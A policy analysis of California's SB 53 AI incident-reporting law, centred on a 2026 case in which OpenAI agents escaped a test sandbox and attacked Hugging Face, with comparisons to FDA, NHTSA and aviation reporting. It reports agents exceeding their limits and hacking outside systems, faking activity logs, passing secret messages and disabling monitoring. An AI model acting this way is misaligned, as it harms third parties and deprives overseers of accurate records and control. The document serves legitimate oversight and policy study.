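More detailed frameworks would solve only part of this. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail as a choice California still has to make in implementing the law, and also want the state to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models. If OpenAI published the scores for each tier, readers could compare them with the results in a system card, but they would still need access to the model, or an evaluator they trusted, to know whether the results were right.

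Models that companies use internally were the hardest to check, since outsiders can't run them. OpenAI applies its risk assessment process to them "in some cases", for the risk of a model getting around oversight, but does not explain which cases. In summer 2026, OpenAI chose to reveal that its agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack, and that is how the public found out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

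## Have officials learned what the public could not?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for six months and OES had a confidential portal for reporting dangerous events. OES later said the attack fell below the reporting threshold. The state attorney general eventually learned something about OpenAI that the company had not told the public, but did so through an investigation and then disclosed it in a lawsuit.

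### The reporting portal

By May 2026, OES had put a link to its portal on the web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries through the portal, and the public can report incidents. The Cal OES page quotes the statute on internal-use summaries and refers readers to the bill for more information. It does not define a critical safety incident or give examples, so a researcher who sees a model do something alarming has to read the statute to find out whether the event counts. OES may advise companies privately.

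OES now has at least one specialist in frontier AI, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice. The attorney general's office also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

The page does not give the number of reports OES has received, and the law does not require OES to account for them before 2027. Lawmakers had no better information on 10 August, when Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face attack. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

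A lack of incident reports would not prove that companies were breaking the law, because they may have had no reportable incidents. Internal-use summaries are a better test of compliance because they are normally due every quarter, and two full quarters had passed by the hearing. OES should have received summaries from any large developer that had assessed the catastrophic risks of using its own models. It could probably have told the committee how many companies had filed without revealing what they wrote, since the confidentiality rules protect the reports themselves.

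### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.

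Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and voluntarily told the public the next day. If the law had required a report, it would have been due by 23 July under New York's 72-hour rule or 4 August under California's 15-day rule.

Some officials also heard about the attack through informal contacts. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico story summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Neither statement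 makes clear who told whom, or when.

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. His statement was well supported for the three kinds of critical safety incident that require actual harm. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the public accounts mention no deaths or injuries, and the known damage was far below catastrophic scale.

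For these three kinds of incident, the seriousness of the developer's failure does not affect whether it must report. If the same agents had escaped and disabled a hospital's equipment, and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report it. Lawmakers chose this design. The California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis describes amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, although it also says the reporting system exists to track "severe or high-risk events".

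The fourth kind, a model's deception of its developer, is harder to rule out. METR investigated the attack and found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. According to the database copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the statute excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. KQED's article describes the exclusion too broadly when it says that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

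The remaining question is whether the faked logs demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the answer is not obvious. There is a good argument that they did, because hundreds of agents that cooperate in an attack and conceal their actions are harder to stop than agents that act in the open. OpenAI could answer that the agents were pursuing a test result and caused limited damage.

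Snow testified about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may have known less about the logs than newspaper readers did by the end of August. OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not address the faked logs.

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. The bill's wording supports his claim. SB 1047 counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured.

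### Other incidents in 2026

Other companies and other OpenAI agents had similar accidents. The table shows how the public learned of four incidents and whether, judging only by public facts, SB 53 required a report.

| Incident | Who told the public | Delay | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days for the breach, 8 for its cause | OES says no, but the deception clause is arguable |
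| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic, on 30 July | Up to four months | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Reuters, in early September | About four months | Probably not |
| OpenAI's internal agents prove able to disable monitoring | OpenAI, in early October | Unknown | Possibly |

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic had no apparent duty to tell California about them, because they caused no reported injuries and nobody has said the models deceived Anthropic. Meta has also disclosed incidents in which its AI systems gained access they should not have had.

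OpenAI had not disclosed the German case, and the public learned of it only because Reuters traced the hijacking to OpenAI's agents. KQED noted that California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, but no comparable rule requires an AI developer to announce that its model did the hacking. If the victim does not notice the intrusion and the developer does not disclose it, the public may never hear of it.

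An OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal raises the question of whether SB 53 covers harm to privacy. The law's definition of an incident has no geographical limit, so harm in Australia could count. But exposing health records is not a bodily injury and would seldom cause enough financial loss to count as a catastrophe. A model could therefore read a whole country's medical records without creating a duty to report, provided it did not deceive its developer.

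An experiment at Anthropic shows how the exception for tests might work. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, and also reached the wider internet, which the challenge did not require. If the model had hidden its escape from Anthropic, the exception would probably apply, because the researcher had asked it to escape. It is less clear whether the exception would cover deception during the steps the researcher had not asked for.

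The monitoring case in the last row of the table is the strongest candidate for a mandatory report. OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this outside a test of deception, the duty to report it would depend mainly on whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may have filed a report with OES, but the confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from finding out if the system worked as intended.

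### What the attorney general found out

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. On 16 November, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, so on this point officials did learn what the public could not.

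They did not learn much else. The office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes the response to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The office apparently received this material after two months of demands.

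Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". This is not a count of losses of control, since an agent can escape its limits without attacking anyone. The public accounts do not give the incidents' dates or severity. No court has tested the allegations.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. These disclosures gave the public far more information than SB 53 required. They also show how much officials depended on OpenAI's willingness to disclose.

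OpenAI did not have to report any of the 80 incidents to OES unless someone was hurt or a model deceived the company in the way the statute describes. Bonta's two claims, that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, rest on laws much older than SB 53. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, neither of which he could get through SB 53's civil penalty.

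Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If true, this would weaken another confidential way for the state to learn of safety concerns, since SB 53 protects certain employees who take them to his office.

Other governments had to ask OpenAI directly. In August, 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress also demanded records, "to little avail," Mission Local reported.

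Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published more about the attack than any other outsiders, after OpenAI invited them to investigate. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore received a detailed account of how the agents behaved, but little independent evidence about the company's conduct.

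Investigators who need a company's permission have reason to accept such terms. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. State officials could have asked the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to ask, but only the attorney general is known to have subpoenaed OpenAI.

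### A lower threshold and the problem of triage

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to expand incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OES was one of those agencies. A month earlier, it had explained why the law did not cover the best-known such incident.

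The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. Its recommendations would give OES a more active role. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency story, reports that OES would have to investigate after every emergency shutdown order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Licensed verifiers would give state regulators unredacted findings. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

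The Carnegie report, published on 10 November, supports wider reporting in general terms. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent and more serious. They want fuller information on incidents, and they want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, though this doesn't discredit the report. Chen is at OES, which receives developers' reports, while one writer now works at Anthropic and one adviser at OpenAI, which have to file them.

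Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also list triage, or deciding which incidents need attention first, among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Triage matters little while companies have to report almost nothing. If lawmakers required companies to report every loss of control, and five companies each had 80 a year, OES would receive 400 reports a year, more than one a day. Most might describe an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website, but one might describe an agent still running out of control on another company's servers, which OES would need to deal with first.

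OES could sort such reports quickly only if they contained the right facts. The four items SB 53 requires do not include whether the incident is over or whether it harmed outsiders. Lowering the reporting threshold without also requiring such facts could make urgent reports harder to find among the minor ones. One solution would be to require a short notice within 48 hours for every loss of control, and a full report only for incidents that affect outsiders or involve deception.

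New York will face the same problem when its office starts receiving reports on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act covers the same four kinds of incident, so it would be just as unclear whether a developer had to report a repeat of the Hugging Face attack there. The Act's shorter deadline wouldn't apply to an event below the reporting threshold. But New York's office might be able to use its rulemaking power to ask for loss-of-control reports without an amendment to the Act. A company would probably argue that the office can't use a rule to widen a definition in the statute.

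### California's first annual report

OES's first annual report on critical safety incidents was not yet due in early December 2026. The State of California's online register of reports owed to the legislature lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027, with another due every year after that (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). In August, the register showed no early filing.

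That due date makes a January report more likely than the statute's wording alone suggests. The register also has a column for links to reports, so anyone should be able to read this one there if OES files it in the usual way.

The report can show whether OES reviewed any critical safety incidents in 2026, and perhaps what kind they were. It would be the first official account of what OES has received in confidence. It does not have to cover internal-use summaries, so it may not answer Bauer-Kahan's question about compliance. If OES stands by its reading of the law, the report will omit the Hugging Face attack unless OES chooses to discuss it as an event below the threshold.

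If OES reported zero incidents, the count would be easier to interpret now than before the summer of 2026, because after the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta nobody could attribute it to models behaving well. The report still could not show whether incidents had fallen outside the narrow definition or companies had failed to report them, because OES can count only the incidents that someone reports.

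Readers could also guess what kind of incident lay behind a count of one. The report would most likely concern a model that deceived its developer, because the other three kinds of incident involve deaths, injuries or damage on a scale that the press would probably have noticed. Many readers would think of OpenAI's October disclosure about monitoring, whether or not OpenAI had filed the report.

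## Does confidentiality produce fuller reports? Evidence from medicine, cars and aviation

Nobody outside government can read whatever incident reports AI companies have sent to OES, so the first year of SB 53 can't show whether secrecy makes companies more candid. Three older American systems give some indirect evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let makers of medical devices report harm in reports the public couldn't see. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes most of what companies tell it about crashes involving automated driving. NASA collects confidential accounts of mistakes from pilots and other aviation workers, and publishes many of them without names.

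### Medical devices

Device makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The agency normally puts each report in MAUDE, a public database that doctors and engineers search for signs of safety problems.

By the late 1990s, the FDA was receiving thousands of reports a month, many of them almost identical, and had about 15 people to review them. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, proposed a shortcut, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the 2019 investigation that exposed the programme. From 2000, a manufacturer could ask for an exemption for a particular device. With an exemption, it sent the FDA a spreadsheet of injuries and malfunctions every three, six or twelve months, and the events did not appear individually in MAUDE. The FDA called this alternative summary reporting. It was meant to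 save reviewers' time, not to make companies more candid.

The programme began with a few devices, all on a public list. It grew to about 100 devices, and the FDA later declined to give reporters the full list. Manufacturers reported 431,000 incidents through the programme in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017.

In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. After a stapler jammed during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons and learned that more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

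The secrecy also distorted comparisons between companies. Medtronic's stapler business used the exemption, but Ethicon, the other major manufacturer, said it did not. Anyone who compared the two in MAUDE would have seen a fuller record for Ethicon. A former device executive told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports when they talked to doctors.

The programme was obscure rather than formally secret. An FDA researcher had mentioned it in a medical journal in 2004, yet Robert Califf, who ran the agency until 2017, said he had never heard of it. KFF Health News found it by following indirect references in public records and questioning the FDA for months. The agency estimated that one formal records request would take 22 months.

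The FDA released 5.7 million of the hidden reports in June 2019. It began reviewing staplers soon after the story appeared, and in October 2021 it moved them into a category with stricter oversight. Officials had held the stapler reports for years, so the timing suggests that publicity prompted them to act, although lawsuits and publicly reported deaths had also drawn attention to the devices.

Outsiders quickly found errors in the released data. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 176 deaths. The programme allowed companies to report deaths only for certain heart valves, and 59 of the 176 were ineligible. Only eight of those 59 seemed to have been corrected in later filings. The FDA replied that the ineligible deaths were 0.001% of all the reports, and that it had revoked some exemptions when companies kept filing ineligible events.

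The FDA's experience gives little support to the idea that companies report more when their reports are confidential. Medtronic publicly reported 1,000 problems with staples (as distinct from staplers) in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended and it had to file the required reports publicly. The article does not give the number of staple problems that Medtronic reported confidentially in 2015, so the total of public and confidential reports may have risen or fallen. The confidential reports were not more detailed either, since a spreadsheet row usually gives a reviewer less information than an individual report.

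More than 5,600 types of device are eligible for the replacement programme, which puts summaries in MAUDE. One entry can stand for 156 events, so counting entries still gives the wrong number of events.

### Self-driving cars and driver assistance

In 2021, NHTSA began ordering companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis.

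A company must report a crash if its system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the impact and the crash:

- killed anyone;
- sent anyone to hospital;
- involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- set off an airbag.

The company has five calendar days to report the crash. For automated driving systems, a crash in which a vehicle has to be towed also triggers a five-day report, and many less serious collisions go into a monthly report. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the claim. This leaves much less room for judgement than SB 53's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk". The penalties are also heavier. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series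 of violations.

NHTSA publishes the data every month. It decided in advance that only three fields on the form could contain confidential business information:

- the version of the driving system;
- whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for;
- the narrative, in which the company describes the crash.

To keep one of these from the public, a company must mark it, give NHTSA the full text and file a request justifying the secrecy. In the narrative, it must bracket the words it wants to hide. NHTSA's lawyers can reject the claim, but the words stay hidden until they decide. Under SB 53, a developer redacts its own published documents, and officials have no automatic right to see what it removed.

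Tesla has used these three exceptions far more than its competitors. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted the narratives in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, so the public can't read most of the narratives that NHTSA collects. The order tells companies to claim only what they can justify, but these narratives were still hidden five years after NHTSA introduced it.

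Tesla's robotaxi crash narratives are a rare case of redacted material later becoming public. Washington, writing for the car news site Torque News, counted 697 incidents that Waymo had reported with full narratives and 18 from Tesla with every narrative redacted. Tesla released its robotaxi narratives in May 2026. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, counted 17 and concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* described two crashes that happened while a remote employee was driving. In one, the employee drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence.

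Little of this looks like a trade secret. Tesla had already told lawmakers that remote operators could drive its cars, and publishing most of the narratives would have helped its reputation. The narratives also allow a small test of whether confidentiality produces fuller reports, because Tesla presumably expected only NHTSA to read them, while Waymo wrote for publication. If Tesla's accounts were consistently fuller than Waymo's, that would be evidence that it does. But seventeen crashes are too few to settle the question, and the two companies may simply have different reporting habits.

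Outsiders have worked around the redactions. Lambert takes the city, month, speed and time of each crash from Tesla's reports and matches them with police accounts and local news stories about fatal accidents. This can show that driver assistance was in use in a crash the press had covered as an ordinary accident, but not why the car crashed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons.

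The limit to three fields still matters, because outsiders can do this matching only with the fields that companies can't hide. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions in a separate inquiry about the Cybercab, and that the public version of Tesla's answer contained no information.

Published data can also mislead. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that the counts are not adjusted for the miles each company's cars drive. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will also report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. AI developers could face the same problem, since a company that monitors its agents closely will find more losses of control than one that rarely checks. Bonta's figure of 80 at OpenAI may partly reflect how well OpenAI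 monitored its agents.

Publicity can reward a company with a good record. Fortune (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had driven more than 127 million miles with 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and contrasted this with Tesla's unexplained crashes. Waymo therefore has a commercial reason to be open, which a company with a worse record lacks.

NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged after a public consultation in 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA named 106 companies as subject to the order and expected about 9,574 filings a year. It said the reports had informed numerous investigations. State transport departments and others raised concerns about the redactions, and NHTSA replied that federal law stopped it from giving the hidden text even to state governments. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments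 to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting "essential to the agency's safety mandate".

Until the 2025 changes, companies filed a report every month even if they had no crashes to declare, so NHTSA could tell a month without crashes from a missing report. OES has no equivalent check on developers that send it nothing.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

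The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job of receiving the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may telephone the reporter for more detail. They then send the strip back and keep no record of the name. They also remove details that could identify the people or airline involved, and put many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as confusing runway markings, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can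 fix it.

Reporters also get limited immunity. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using a report against the person who filed it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not impose a fine or suspension as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit to fly;
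- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed a report within 10 days.

The returned strip serves as proof of filing. The FAA can still put the violation on the person's record.

The system received a few hundred reports a month in its early years and, outside the pandemic, has recently received roughly 100,000 a year. Many describe errors that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, such as a crew setting the wrong altitude and correcting it before anyone noticed. This is the best evidence that people are more candid in confidence.

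It is hard to tell how much of this comes from confidentiality, because pilots who report also gain protection from a penalty. The number of reports has also grown because airlines now pass on reports from their own internal programmes and filing online is easier than posting a form. The FAA's first attempt suggests that it matters who receives the reports, but the agency ran it too briefly for a good comparison.

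The system also shows that officials can publish a report while keeping the reporter's name secret. Researchers can read thousands of first-hand accounts and look for patterns that NASA missed. But they can't tell from these accounts how often an error happens, because reporting is voluntary and NASA does not verify most reports. Passengers can't use the accounts to compare airlines either.

Aviation switches to a public process after an accident, when the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, names the airline and publishes its findings. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer reports even a fatal loss of control to officials in confidence, and neither law requires a public investigation.

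### How the state laws compare

The table sets the two confidential channels under the state laws beside the older systems.

| | FDA summary reports, 2000–2019 | NHTSA crash order | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers | 106 named companies | Individual aviation workers | A handful of developers |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
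| Yearly volume | 481,000 incidents in 2017 | About 9,574 filings expected | Roughly 100,000 reports | Not known |
| What the public sees | Almost nothing until 2019 | Most fields of each report | Many reports, without names | Anonymised yearly totals for incidents |
| Protection from penalties | None | None | Limited immunity | None |

The state channels most resemble the FDA's programme. Companies report on themselves to a regulator and file internal-use summaries quarterly. The existence of the state channels is more public, because anyone can read the statutes and officials must produce a yearly report on incidents. But the contents are less accessible. People could request details of device incidents under the federal Freedom of Information Act, though the process was slow, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt the filings from state records requests.

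Unlike the state laws, NHTSA's order uses a standard form, so readers can compare one company's crashes with another's, and it considers confidentiality separately for each field. If OES treated its four required items this way, it could publish the month of an incident, its category and whether it happened during internal use, and withhold the company's description. Those fields might still identify the company, but NHTSA routinely publishes company names.

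The state laws also lack the aviation system's main strengths. Developers get no immunity for what they report, and either office can pass an incident report to the attorney general, who can sue. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, only deception can count as a near miss. Neither law requires officials to publish the individual reports with the names removed.

The states could not easily copy that last feature either, because the aviation system depends on having so many reporters. If NASA publishes an account of a crew that descended too early near a large airport one March, the account could have come from any of thousands of pilots. To disguise which of a few AI companies had reported that a model disabled its monitoring, officials would have to remove the model's purpose, the date and the way the monitoring failed. Another developer would need those details to check its own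 systems.

One reporter's silence also matters more when there are fewer reporters. NASA loses little if one pilot decides not to file, but if one of five AI companies decides that an event falls below the threshold, officials lose up to a fifth of their sources, possibly including the most important one.

Company reports also differ from pilot reports because a pilot describes a personal mistake and is personally protected for doing so, while a company's report passes through managers and lawyers whose job is to protect the company. An engineer who notices that an agent has escaped its limits is a closer counterpart to the pilot. The AI companies employ thousands of people, so a neutral body could hide an engineer's identity more easily than a company's. SB 53 protects some of these employees when they disclose a violation or a serious danger, but it has no system for routine reports of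 near misses.

The FDA and NHTSA can also act on the reports they receive, by tightening controls on a device or opening an investigation that leads to a recall. OES has no comparable power over a model. Bommasani and colleagues expected that existing regulators could address some of the risks that reports uncover without new AI-specific powers. Bonta similarly relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI.

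### Why the older systems can't settle the question

None of the three systems shows how the same people report the same events with and without confidentiality. The FDA's exemption changed the format and timing of reports as well as who could read them, pilots received immunity along with confidentiality, and Tesla chose its own redactions. The most useful evidence would come from a single industry that moved from public to confidential reporting, or the reverse, while its other rules stayed the same.

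The cases that become known are also a biased sample. The hidden stapler reports made news because surgeons had lacked information they needed. If a confidential warning leads an agency to have a fault fixed, reporters may never hear of it. The record of exposed programmes will therefore make secrecy look worse than it is, by an amount nobody can measure.

In medicine and on the roads, outsiders also had evidence of their own. Kwazneski saw a stapler jam, and Lambert could match Tesla's reports to deaths the police had recorded. Users and researchers could do something similar for AI models on sale, but not for those a company uses only internally. If the company published its account of an internal incident, the public would have nothing else to check it against.
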